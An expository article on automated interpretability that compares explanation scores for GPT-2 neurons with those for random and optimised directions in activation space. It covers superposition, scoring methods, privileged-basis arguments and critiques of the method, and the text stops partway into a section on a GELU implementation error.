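# Scoring explanations of language-model neurons against random directions

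## Neurons, directions and explanation scores

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what some part of another responds to. In the best-known version, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write an explanation for every neuron in the older and much smaller GPT-2 XL, then measured how well each explanation predicted the neuron's activity. OpenAI, where they worked, presented the method as a way to study neurons at scale, since researchers had until then inspected them by hand, which nobody can do for a network with tens of billions of parameters.

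The method assumes that a neuron is a sensible thing to explain. One way to check this is to score explanations of arbitrary mixtures of neurons the same way and see whether they score lower.

### Neurons and directions

A transformer language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of blocks. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a block as an attention layer, which determines which other tokens to draw on, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which computes activations from the updated stream.

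The MLP layer takes the residual-stream vector x, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function f to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix:

h = f(W₁x + b₁),  output = W₂h + b₂

A simple choice of f replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A neuron is one entry of h, taken after f is applied. GPT-2 XL has 48 MLP layers with 6,400 neurons each, 307,200 in all.

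A direction is a weighted sum of neurons, with the weights scaled so that their squares add up to one. Its activity on a token is the dot product of the weights with h. Suppose a layer had only two neurons, with activations 3 and 4 on some token. The direction (0.6, 0.8) then has activity 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The direction (1, 0) has activity 3 and is the same as the first neuron, since a neuron is a direction with all its weight in one place. A random direction is drawn so that every orientation is equally likely. Applying one random rotation to all the neuron axes gives a rotated basis, which is a full set of perpendicular directions that carries the same information as the neurons.

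A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from a rotated set. The neurons of an MLP layer are an obvious candidate, since the function f acts on each of them separately. No such function acts on the individual coordinates of the residual stream, so in theory they should be no more likely to encode information than random directions. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that in practice they do stand out somewhat, and tentatively attributes this to the optimiser used in training.

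### Polysemanticity and superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. No short description fits such a neuron well, which is one of the main reasons some researchers prefer to look for directions instead. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that one can often find a linear combination of neurons that encodes a single feature, a property of the input that the network represents.

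Superposition is a proposed cause. A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but a network may have a use for many more than d features. It can fit them in by letting their directions overlap. The overlap causes some interference, but not much if each feature occurs rarely, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using very small networks trained on synthetic data. In one example, they varied how often five features occurred when the network had only two dimensions to hold them.

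*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, which are easy to confuse. A layer could have 512 neurons and exactly 512 features, each on its own perpendicular direction, with none of those directions aligned with a neuron. Every neuron would then respond to a mixture of features, making it polysemantic, but there would be no superposition, and the right rotation would separate the features. So polysemantic neurons alone do not prove that a layer has more features than dimensions.

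A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activation vectors. Its hidden layer is usually several times wider than the vector, and training pushes it to use only a few hidden units at a time. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) examined SAEs that use fewer than 60 at a time. Each hidden unit, or SAE feature, contributes one direction to the rebuilt vector, and researchers hope these directions are less mixed than the neurons.

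### Explain, simulate, score

Scoring uses three models. The subject model is the one under study, the explainer writes the explanation, and the simulator uses the explanation to predict activations. Details vary between experiments. The following numbers come from *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), which adapts the procedure of Bills and colleagues.

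1. Run the subject model over 50,000 fragments of web text, 64 tokens each, and record the unit's activation on every token. Rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations. Show five of them to the explainer (GPT-4), with the activation of each token, and ask when the unit is active. The answer is usually a phrase, such as "legal terms and court case references".
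3. Give the phrase to the simulator (GPT-3.5) along with ten new fragments, but without the real activations. Ask it for a predicted activation on each token.
4. Compute the correlation between predicted and real activations. That number is the simulation score.

The correlation is Pearson's. With a for the real activations, s for the simulated ones, and ā and s̄ for their means over all the tokens,

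r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² ]

It runs from −1 to 1, and predictions unrelated to the truth give about 0. Take an invented neuron that the explainer has labelled "colour words", and the six tokens of "The red kite cost nine pounds":

| Token | Real activation a | Predicted s | a − ā | s − s̄ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 | 6 |
| red | 8 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 35 |
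| kite | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| cost | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 | 6 |
| nine | 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| pounds | 6 | 0 | 3 | −2 | −6 |

The means are ā = 3 and s̄ = 2. The products of the deviations sum to 39, and the squared deviations sum to 56 for a and 66 for s, so r = 39 / √(56 × 66) ≈ 0.64. Polysemanticity lowers the score here because the neuron activates on both "red" and sums of money, and the explanation covers only "red". If the neuron had not activated on "nine" and "pounds", the same predictions would have scored 0.98.

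Multiplying all the predictions by ten, or adding five to each, would not change r. The simulator only has to get the pattern right, which makes it easier to compare neurons with directions whose activity has a quite different range. Real scores are often modest. Cunningham and colleagues report a score of 0.55 for an SAE feature explained as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", and a score of −0.11, worse than having no explanation, for another explained as "actions performed by a subject or object".

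According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), Bills and colleagues regarded a different test as the gold standard, in which they overwrote the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the subject model's output changed. That test takes a lot of compute, so they mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

### Which text, and which task

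The score depends heavily on the choice of fragments in step 3. Top-and-random scoring uses an even mixture of fragments that activate the unit strongly and fragments picked at random, while random-only scoring leaves out the strong ones. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that random fragments would be the fairer test given enough text. But ten fragments hold only 640 tokens, and most units are active so rarely that a sample of that size will probably miss their strong activations altogether. The mixture includes those activations, but because half the text is selected for them, a simulator can get a fair correlation by telling the two halves apart. In the experiments by Cunningham and colleagues, random-only scores were much lower than top-and-random scores.

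Simulation can also give high scores to explanations that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that published an open-source scoring pipeline in July 2024, illustrates this with an SAE feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is wrong because it covers every other use of the word, but a simulator that marks every "stop" can still reach a high correlation. The explanation "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "stop" after "won't".

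The group's two alternatives treat an explanation as a classifier. In detection, a model reads the explanation and a few passages and picks out those on which the unit is active. EleutherAI used fifty activating passages, five from each tenth of the unit's activation range, and twenty random passages on which the unit was inactive, and showed them five at a time in mixed order. In fuzzing, every passage activates the unit and has some tokens marked, and the model judges whether the marks are in the right place. If the unit responds to idioms, a correct passage has the marks around "over the moon", and an incorrect one has them around other tokens. Five of every seven passages were marked correctly.

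Chance is about 0.5 on both tasks but 0 for the correlation used in simulation scoring, so a detection score of 0.6 and a simulation score of 0.6 are very different results. Detection only requires the model to recognise the kind of passage, not to locate the active token. Paulo and colleagues note that an explanation that names the right token but not its context can therefore do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. In EleutherAI's tests, the average of detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, which suggests that the methods measure related things but are not interchangeable.

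### The comparison with random directions

A mean simulation score of 0.3 would be hard to interpret on its own, because a random direction might score 0.3 too. Any direction's activity depends on the text, and text is full of regularities that the explainer is good at spotting. Researchers therefore draw random directions in the same layer, score them the same way, and subtract their mean score from that of the neurons. We call this difference the neuron gap. If neurons are natural units, their explanations should score higher than those of random directions, and the gap should be clearly positive. The gap should be close to zero if the network's features lie at angles unrelated to the neuron axes, since a neuron would then be just another arbitrary direction.

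Scores for neurons and random directions are comparable only if both come from exactly the same steps. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored SAE features while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. In the language model Pythia-160M, the mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending only on which of four text collections they used. A gap of that size between a neuron score from one paper and a random-direction score from another could therefore be due entirely to the choice of text. They also found that the ranking of features changed almost completely when they drew a fresh sample of passages from the same collection. The ten best features on one draw were hardly more likely than chance to be the ten best on the next. Averages over many units are much steadier than individual scores, and averages are enough to measure the gap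 between neurons and random directions.

The question is older than automated explanations, and the early answers conflict. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most activated single units in image classifiers, then did the same for random combinations of units in the same layer. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images shared a stroke or a loop for random directions as well as for units. AlexNet, a larger network trained on photographs, gave a similar impression. They concluded that meaning is in the activation space as a whole rather than in individual units. This is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, because they judged the images by eye, without a score or a comparison set of randomly chosen images. The method also covers only the strongest activations, and they noted that it leaves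 the rest of a unit's behaviour unexplained.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, counted matches with labelled concepts instead of judging by eye, and got the opposite result. They used images in which people had labelled concepts such as objects, parts, materials and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they marked the image regions where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5 per cent. They then measured the overlap between these regions and each labelled concept, as the area shared by both divided by the area covered by either. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded 0.04. When they applied a random rotation to the layer and counted again, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Partial rotations reduced the number less, and the reduction grew with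 the angle.

The rotation preserved the information in the layer, because the next layer could undo it and classify exactly as before. It removed much of the alignment between concepts and single axes, though a fifth of the count survived even a full random rotation. Since the count is of distinct concepts, some of the drop could come from several rotated directions matching the same concept. That is unlikely to explain the whole drop. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the work, reports that for most concepts the best single unit matched better than the best direction after rotation.

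In language models, random directions again looked about as interpretable as single coordinates. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, gave annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether a set came from the top activations of some direction or was drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for single coordinates, 82 per cent of those for random directions, and 14 per cent of those drawn at random. Szegedy and colleagues had no control like the randomly drawn sets, whose low rate shows that the patterns were mostly real. But the patterns changed with the source of the text. Coordinate 221 seemed to stand for questions about the meaning of songs when the sentences came from the website Quora, and for historical events when they came from Wikipedia. On average, a coordinate showed 2.5 different patterns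 across four collections of text.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to geometry. BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common, whether or not the direction encodes it. The same may well be true of the digits with matching strokes. This is a good reason to test an explanation on passages the explainer has not seen, including passages with weak activity. But the experiment used coordinates of BERT's final-layer vector for a special token that stands for the whole sentence, not MLP neurons, so the result doesn't show how MLP neurons would compare.

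## What a random direction measures in an MLP layer

The neurons of an MLP layer form a privileged basis because rotating the numbers before applying the function f generally gives a different result from rotating them afterward.

### The rotation argument

Without bias terms, the hidden activations are h = f(Wx), where f is assumed here to replace negative numbers with zero. If a layer has two neurons and Wx = (−1, 1) for some input, the activations are (0, 1). Let R be a rotation by 45 degrees. Rotating the activations gives R f(Wx) = (−0.71, 0.71), which carries the same information in different coordinates. Building the rotation into the weights instead gives f(RWx). Since RWx = (−1.41, 0), the activations are then (0, 0). No later matrix can recover the signal, because any matrix times a zero vector is zero.

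In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which matrices can be applied before such a function f with the same effect as applying some matrix after it. For the function that zeroes negative numbers, these matrices can only reorder the neurons, multiply them by positive numbers, or both. A random rotation has almost no chance of being one of them. They checked this on a small image classifier by transforming one layer's weights, freezing the network up to that layer and retraining the rest. Random rotations reduced accuracy much more than random reordering and rescaling did.

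A rotation of the residual stream, by contrast, cancels out before it reaches f. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, give a short proof. Replace x with Rx, put the reverse rotation Rᵀ into the MLP layer's first matrix, and put R into its second:

RW₂ f(W₁Rᵀ · Rx) = RW₂ f(W₁x)

The function f receives the same numbers as before, and the output is rotated to match the stream. The one complication is that transformers rescale the stream before each layer. RMSNorm divides the vector by a measure of its length, which no rotation changes. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, though engineers can move that step into the neighbouring matrices.

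Anthropic tested the argument by rotating the whole residual stream of a 200-million-parameter model that used a version of RMSNorm. The test loss hardly changed from about 3.02. This fits Anthropic's suspicion that training causes the stream's unusual coordinates. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reproduced these coordinates in a 12-million-parameter model and points to Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's update separately, as the cause.

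The same difference between the residual stream and the MLP layer arises in model compression. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) rotates activations to remove extreme coordinates, so that 4 bits are enough to store each number. In the residual stream, it absorbs the rotation into the weights, which adds no computation when the model runs. For the MLP layer's hidden activations, it has to insert an extra operation after f and undo it in the second matrix. Llama and Gemma models use gated MLP layers, which multiply f(W_gate x) by W_up x, coordinate by coordinate. *DartQuant* (2025) notes that neither W_gate nor W_up can absorb the rotation.

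Researchers who score random directions rotate the layer's activations after applying the activation function f. A random direction therefore measures a weighted sum of the existing neurons' outputs, whereas another neuron that the network might have had would apply f to its own input.

All this could lead features to align with neurons, but it does not prove that they do. *Toy Models of Superposition* treats a privileged basis as the minimum condition for asking whether neurons are interpretable, and superposition as a pressure against that alignment. Experiments on image classifiers give some evidence that the function f matters in practice. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test of Bau and colleagues on ResNet-50 and again found fewer interpretable units after rotation. When they trained a version without the nonlinear function at the outputs of its blocks, rotation no longer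 reduced the number. In ConvNeXt, which also lacks a nonlinear function there, rotation increased the number. However, both networks without the function had far fewer interpretable units to begin with, so they had fewer to lose.

### The best match for a random direction

A simple model gives an idea of how badly a random direction should score. Suppose a layer has n neurons whose activations are independent and have the same variance σ². A direction with weights w₁, …, wₙ has activity d = Σ wⱼhⱼ. The squared weights add up to one, so d also has variance σ². Its covariance with neuron i is wᵢσ², because the other neurons are independent of hᵢ and contribute nothing. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

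corr(d, hᵢ) = wᵢσ² / (σ · σ) = wᵢ

Even if the explainer described neuron i perfectly and the simulator predicted its activation on every token without error, that description would score only wᵢ as an explanation of the direction.

To find the largest weight, it helps to know how to draw a random direction. The standard method is to draw n numbers from a normal distribution and rescale the resulting vector to length one. Each weight is then roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The chance that a normal variable lies more than z standard deviations from its mean is at most 2e^(−z²/2). The expected number of weights beyond that point is therefore at most 2n e^(−z²/2), which equals one when z = √(2 ln(2n)). The largest weight should be somewhere near there:

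max |wᵢ| ≈ √(2 ln(2n) / n)

Each MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. For n = 3,072, the formula gives 0.075, which is slightly high. A more exact calculation gives about 0.067. With either value, a perfect explanation of the best-represented neuron would predict almost nothing about the direction.

An explanation could also cover several neurons at once. The squared correlations of independent neurons add up, but they are all tiny. To score 0.3, the explanation would have to describe the 33 or so best-represented neurons perfectly and in the right proportions, including the ones with negative weights, which a short phrase is unlikely to do.

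These figures are for ordinary text, which random-only scoring uses. In top-and-random scoring, a single neuron may supply much of the activity on some of the strongly activating fragments, so a random direction could score above 0.075 even if the model were exactly right.

### Why mixing removes heavy tails

Random mixing also changes the shape of the activity distribution. Excess kurtosis is one measure of that shape. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. Subtracting 3 makes it zero for a normal distribution. It is large for a unit that is nearly always quiet and occasionally very active. For example, a neuron that is either on or off has an excess kurtosis of 100 if it is on for about one token in 105.

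For a sum of independent neurons with equal variances and the same excess kurtosis κ, the excess kurtosis of the direction is

κ_d = κ Σ wᵢ⁴

The fourth powers make this very small unless one weight dominates. Their average follows from the way of drawing a direction. Let g be the vector of n standard normal numbers before rescaling. Then gᵢ = |g| wᵢ, where |g| is the length of g, and the length is independent of the direction. The average of gᵢ⁴ is 3 and the average of |g|⁴ is n(n + 2), so the average of wᵢ⁴ is 3 / (n(n + 2)). Adding up n such terms gives

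average of κ_d = 3κ / (n + 2)

With 3,072 neurons, the factor 3/(n + 2) is just under one thousandth. If every neuron has an excess kurtosis of 100, a random direction has an excess kurtosis of about 0.1, so its distribution is hard to tell from a normal one.

This affects the explainer because a rarely active neuron is active on a small set of tokens that may have something in common. A direction whose activity is nearly normally distributed has no such set, since its top fragments are only a little more active than thousands of others. An explanation based on those fragments leaves out most of what determines the direction's activity. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar argument about features in general. By the central limit theorem, the interference from many other active features should be roughly normally distributed, so a heavy tail should distinguish a real feature. In their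 data, heavier-tailed units tended to score higher, but the relationship was weak.

Anthropic's rotation experiments show the same mixing effect in kurtosis computed across the coordinates of one token's residual stream vector, rather than across tokens for one unit. The coordinates had heavy tails, but after a random rotation their kurtosis was almost exactly that of a normal distribution.

### Where the simple model fails

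Real neurons are correlated. Suppose every neuron's activation includes a bit of one shared pattern, just enough to give any two neurons a correlation of 0.1. A direction whose weights add up to 1, a typical size for the sum, then has a correlation of about 0.32 with the shared pattern, more than four times the best match in the simple model. If the pattern is easy to describe, such as "text in capital letters", the same explanation will get a fair score for many random directions. If the pattern is hard to describe, it will still make up part of every direction's activity but won't help the explainer, so scores could fall.

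Neurons also differ in variance. If one neuron among 3,072 has a hundred times the variance of the others, a random direction that gives it only a typical weight has a correlation of about 0.18 with that neuron. The neuron's explanation could therefore recur for directions that have nothing else in common.

More generally, an MLP layer's variance may be concentrated in a few directions, each involving many neurons. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, measured this concentration with the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the layer's principal directions (perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated). The ratio equals the number of directions if all the variances are the same and is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. They trained small Llama-style models of 70, 130 and 250 million parameters,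 each with MLP layers of eight different widths. The participation ratio grew roughly as the width to the power of 0.4 to 0.6, so doubling the width increased it by only a third to a half, though the fit was poor for two of the three model sizes. Another measure, more sensitive to directions with small variance, grew almost in proportion to the width, so most of the directions a wider layer adds carry little variance.

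The effective number of patterns in a random direction's activity may therefore be much smaller than n. If 100 directions shared all the variance equally, a random direction's correlation with the best match among them would be about 0.27 rather than 0.075. If the activity along those 100 directions were also independent, with an excess kurtosis of 100, a random direction would have an excess kurtosis of about 3. Both changes should make random directions easier to explain if people have words for the dominant patterns. This isn't guaranteed, because principal directions depend only on variances and correlations and can be mixtures of features.

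The model also assumes that each neuron has a single thing to describe, whereas features may be spread over many neurons. If the features have equal variance and perpendicular directions, spreading them doesn't change the scores of random directions, which are equally likely to point anywhere. It does lower the neurons' scores, which shrinks the neuron gap. A feature spread evenly over 100 neurons, for example, has a correlation of 0.1 with each of them. Superposition can also lower the random score. If many more independent features than neurons share the variance equally, the number of features replaces n in the formula for the best match. With 100,000 features, the best match falls from 0.075 to about 0.016.

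How far features spread is an open question, but for some tasks a few neurons seem to be enough. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that account for the choice between singular and plural verbs in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of it, counting the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two. In a comparison that selected units another way, the sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates from the MLP layer's output, where no nonlinear function acts on each coordinate. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the privileged basis. But a small set can contain neurons that are hard to describe. One of the most influential had positive activations on the English word "it" and negative activations on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

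### What each control keeps fixed

Uniformly drawn random directions, also called isotropic directions, are one possible control. Other controls keep more of the neurons' properties or randomise something else, and are used to answer different questions.

| Control | What it keeps | What it changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic directions | Network, text, explainer and simulator | Weights on the neurons | Do neurons score higher than arbitrary mixtures of neurons? |
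| Full rotation | All of the above, plus the layer's total information and number of units | The whole set of axes | Do the neurons, as a set, cover more describable patterns than another set of axes? |
| Covariance-matched directions | Network and text, plus the tendency of activations to vary more in some directions | The particular mixture | Do neurons score higher than mixtures that favour the layer's main patterns? |
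| Thresholded directions | How often the unit is active | Which tokens it is active on | Do neurons score higher only because they are rarely active? |
| Shuffled explanations | Units, their activity and the wording of the explanations | Which explanation goes with which unit | Does an explanation predict its own unit better than it predicts others? |
| Untrained network | Architecture and text | The learned weights | Does the neuron gap depend on training? |

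Isotropic directions and a full rotation give the same expected mean score, because each axis of a randomly rotated basis is itself an isotropic direction. The full rotation is useful for questions about whole sets of units. Bau and colleagues needed one because they counted distinct concepts. Separately drawn directions might have overlapped or missed part of the space, which alone could have lowered the count.

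Some researchers object that isotropic directions are a weak baseline. The objection arose in experiments that add a vector to a model's activations and measure how much its predictions change. Jack Lindsey and Wes Gurnee used isotropic baselines in such experiments, and both warned that this might be a problem because real activations are not isotropic. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this in the residual stream of GPT-2 small in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and used the difference between two of them as the direction. These covariance-matched directions changed the predictions more than isotropic ones did. SAE feature directions all had a larger effect than the isotropic baseline, but only some had a larger effect than the covariance-matched baseline, depending on the type of autoencoder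 and how many features it used at a time.

Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in an earlier matched baseline, which pointed from the current activation towards an artificial one. Moving in that direction subtracts part of the current activation, and the subtraction alone increased the effect on the predictions. A more realistic control can therefore introduce an unintended difference.

The objection also applies to explanation scores, but less strongly. Suppose one pattern has ten times the variance of another. On average, it contributes ten times as much to the variance of an isotropic direction's activity, so isotropic directions already reflect the layer's main patterns. It contributes a hundred times as much for a covariance-matched direction, because the direction also puts more weight on it. If the main patterns are easy to describe, matched directions should score higher than isotropic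 ones and leave a smaller neuron gap. A gap that appears only against isotropic directions would suggest that neurons reflect the main patterns better than an average direction does, but not necessarily that the neuron axes are special.

Thresholding can make a random direction as sparse as a neuron. Cunningham and colleagues replaced negative activity in their random directions with zero, but a direction with roughly normal activity around zero is still active on half of all tokens after this change. To match a neuron active on 1 per cent of tokens, the cutoff would have to be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Thresholding also creates a heavy tail by itself. Replacing the negative half of a normal distribution with zeros raises its excess kurtosis from 0 to about 2.4 without making the direction more meaningful. If neurons still score higher than directions that are active equally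 rarely, rarity alone cannot explain the difference.

Shuffling the explanations among units should reduce the score to chance. The score may stay above chance if the explanations are vague enough to fit many units, or if the units share a pattern. Shuffling is especially informative for random directions. If they score almost as well with one another's explanations as with their own, the explainer has described patterns common to the whole layer, and their good scores don't show that each direction has its own meaning.

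An untrained network applies f to every coordinate, so it has a privileged basis without having learned any features. Its neurons might still score higher than random directions, because f can make their activations sparser and different tokens enter the network as different vectors. Subtracting this gap in scores from the trained network's gap gives a rough estimate of how much training contributes.

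*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs with some components frozen at random values and the rest trained as usual. Their explanation scores were comparable to those of fully trained SAEs, even when the directions had to stay close to their random starting points.

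## GPT-2 small: neurons, random directions and optimised directions

Polysemantic neurons may have no good short description, so in one experiment in the original GPT-2 study, Bills and colleagues started from random directions and searched for directions that do. Leo Gao, who had the idea, ran the search in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Atkinson and Feucht report that the optimised directions had a mean top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

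### The search loop

Each search alternates between rewriting the explanation and moving the direction.

1. Draw a random direction.
2. Have GPT-4 explain it and the simulator predict its activity, as for a neuron.
3. Treat the predictions as constants, and change the direction's weights slightly so that its real activity correlates better with them.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new direction.

Step 3 simplifies the problem by treating the predictions as constants. Changing the weights changes the top fragments, which may change GPT-4's wording and then the predictions. That chain isn't differentiable because it passes through written text. With the predictions fixed, the correlation is a differentiable function of the weights.

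Let w be the direction's weights, Σ the covariance matrix of the neurons, σ_s the standard deviation of the predictions, and c a list of the covariances between each neuron and the predictions. The score is then

r(w) = cᵀw / (σ_s σ_d),  where σ_d = √(wᵀΣw)

and its gradient, the direction of steepest increase, is

∇r = (c − (cᵀw / σ_d²) Σw) / (σ_s σ_d)

The term c adds weight to neurons that are active where the simulator predicts activity. The term with Σw subtracts weight from neurons that follow the direction's current activity, whether or not the simulator predicts it. So a neuron gains weight if it fits the explanation better than the direction does.

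If two uncorrelated neurons each have variance 1, and the predictions have standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.7 with the first neuron and 0.1 with the second, then the direction (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.50. The gradient is (0.4, −0.3). Adding it to the direction gives (1.0, 0.5), or (0.89, 0.45) after rescaling to length one, and the score rises to 0.67. The best possible direction for these predictions is (0.99, 0.14), which scores 0.71. In the real loop, GPT-4 would then explain the new direction from its top fragments, and a different explanation could change the predictions and therefore the best direction.

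If the explanation stayed fixed, the gradient would be zero at weights proportional to Σ⁻¹c. These are the weights linear regression would give for predicting the simulator's output from the neurons. Step 3 is therefore a few steps of training a linear probe (a weighted sum fitted to detect a chosen property) for the property described in the explanation.

### Comparing the gaps

Unless random directions averaged below zero, neurons in this layer could have outscored them by at most 0.147 on average. The optimised directions outscored the neurons by 0.571, nearly four times that limit.

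This pattern fits a weakly privileged basis. The function f may partly align some features with the neuron axes, giving neurons a small advantage over arbitrary mixtures. Most of the patterns that GPT-4 can describe would still lie along other directions, where an optimiser can find them but a random draw almost never will. The scores are harder to reconcile with a strongly privileged basis, in which most neurons each represent one describable thing, because neurons would then have scored much closer to the best directions. But an upper limit on the gap between neurons and random directions doesn't show that there is a gap, so these two means are also compatible with a basis that is not privileged at all.

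The neurons' low scores can't be entirely due to a weak explainer and simulator, because the same method reached 0.718 on optimised directions in the same layer. That weakness could still be part of the reason. Bills and colleagues point out that a neuron might represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. Such a neuron would score badly even if it were a natural unit of the network, and the optimiser would move away from it towards a direction that is easier to explain.

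The choice of layer 10 may also have lowered the neurons' scores. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, a 2024 paper that reuses the activation data from GPT-2 XL, reports a mean score of about 0.15 across all 307,200 of that model's neurons, with lower scores in later layers. If GPT-2 small follows the same pattern, the optimised directions would have had a smaller lead over neurons in an earlier layer.

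### Why 0.718 is an unfair rival

Neurons are directions, so the best direction for a given explanation can never score lower than the best neuron for it, at least on the text used for the optimisation. A search over all directions should therefore find higher scores even if neurons are excellent units. The optimised scores are also for the directions the loop ended on, whereas the neuron mean includes every neuron the explainer failed on.

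The optimiser can also combine small contributions from many neurons. The squared correlations of uncorrelated neurons add up, so the right mixture of two hundred such neurons with a correlation of only 0.05 each would score √(200 × 0.0025) ≈ 0.71. That is about what the optimised directions scored, although none of these neurons would be useful as a detector on its own.

With 3,072 weights, the optimiser may also fit noise. A full regression on the 640 tokens of ten fragments could normally match any set of predictions exactly, including nonsense. Even with 10,000 independent tokens, a regression fitted to predictions unrelated to the neurons should explain about 3,072 / 10,000 of their variance, a correlation of roughly 0.55. A few gradient steps from a random start fit much less noise than a full regression, but the score is only meaningful on fragments that the optimiser has not used.

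Even on fresh fragments, the score can miss mistakes in an explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a 2023 critique that also tests the explanations by intervening on the network, shows that an explanation can get a perfect top-and-random score when half of what it covers is wrong. Suppose an explanation correctly covers the tokens that activate a neuron but also covers others that don't, and that these wrong tokens make up one in 10,000 tokens of ordinary text. The top fragments are chosen because they activate the neuron strongly, so they may well contain none of the wrong tokens. The five random fragments hold 320 tokens, and the chance that none of them is wrong is 0.9999³²⁰, or about 97 per cent. If neither set contains a wrong token, the mistake doesn't lower the score.

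The same critique tested 300 of the top-scoring explanations on whether they picked out the right tokens. On average, 64 per cent of the tokens an explanation covered activated the neuron, and the explanation covered 50 per cent of the tokens that activated it. Performance on this test had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. So among explanations that already scored highly, which is the range the optimiser was working in, a higher score did not indicate a more accurate explanation.

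Optimisation can fix some of this. If GPT-4's explanation of a direction is too broad, optimisation can move the direction until it is active on everything the explanation covers, whereas a neuron is fixed and its explanation stays wrong. But the loop then finds directions that fit GPT-4's phrases, and a linear probe can detect many properties from a language model's activations, such as the identity of the current token, that the network may never use. Some of the optimised directions could be little more than detectors for a common word, and Bills and colleagues say that most of their best-explained neurons are not very interesting.

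Atkinson and Feucht put the average optimised direction's score of 0.718 above roughly 98.5 per cent of neurons. A correlation of 0.718 means that the explanation accounts for 0.718² ≈ 52 per cent of the variance, and *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* counts 5,203 neurons, of about 307,000, with explanations that account for more than half. That is 1.7 per cent, close to the 1.5 per cent implied by Atkinson and Feucht's figure. However, the 307,000 neurons are in GPT-2 XL, and when OpenAI released explanations for GPT-2 small in July 2023, it warned that the two sets of results were not directly comparable because the method was slightly different. If 1.5 per cent of the neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 small also scored at least 0.718, that would be about 46 neurons.

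It therefore matters how many different directions the loop can find. If a thousand searches kept ending at the same few dozen directions, the mean score would be just as high, but the searches would have found no more describable units than the neurons already provide. One check is the cosine between the final directions, which typically has an absolute value of about 0.02 for two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions. The correlation between the directions' activities is a better test because neurons are correlated with one another, so even two perpendicular directions can follow the same dominant pattern in the layer and be active on nearly the same tokens.

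A fairer comparison would give neurons some of the same advantages by finding the neuron that best fits each final explanation, then scoring that neuron and the optimised direction on fresh text. If the neuron scored nearly as well, the optimisation loop would mostly have been rediscovering neurons; otherwise, the pattern described would really be a mixture of neurons. Sparse autoencoders avoid part of the problem because their training uses no explanations, so the explanation score remains an independent test of the directions they find.

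### The GELU error

In August 2023, three months after publication, OpenAI disclosed that it had run the GPT-2 models with the wrong version of their activation function, GELU. OpenAI had used an optimised implementation that gives slightly different values from the original. GELU multiplies each number x by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so 2 becomes about 1.95 and −2 becomes about −0.05.

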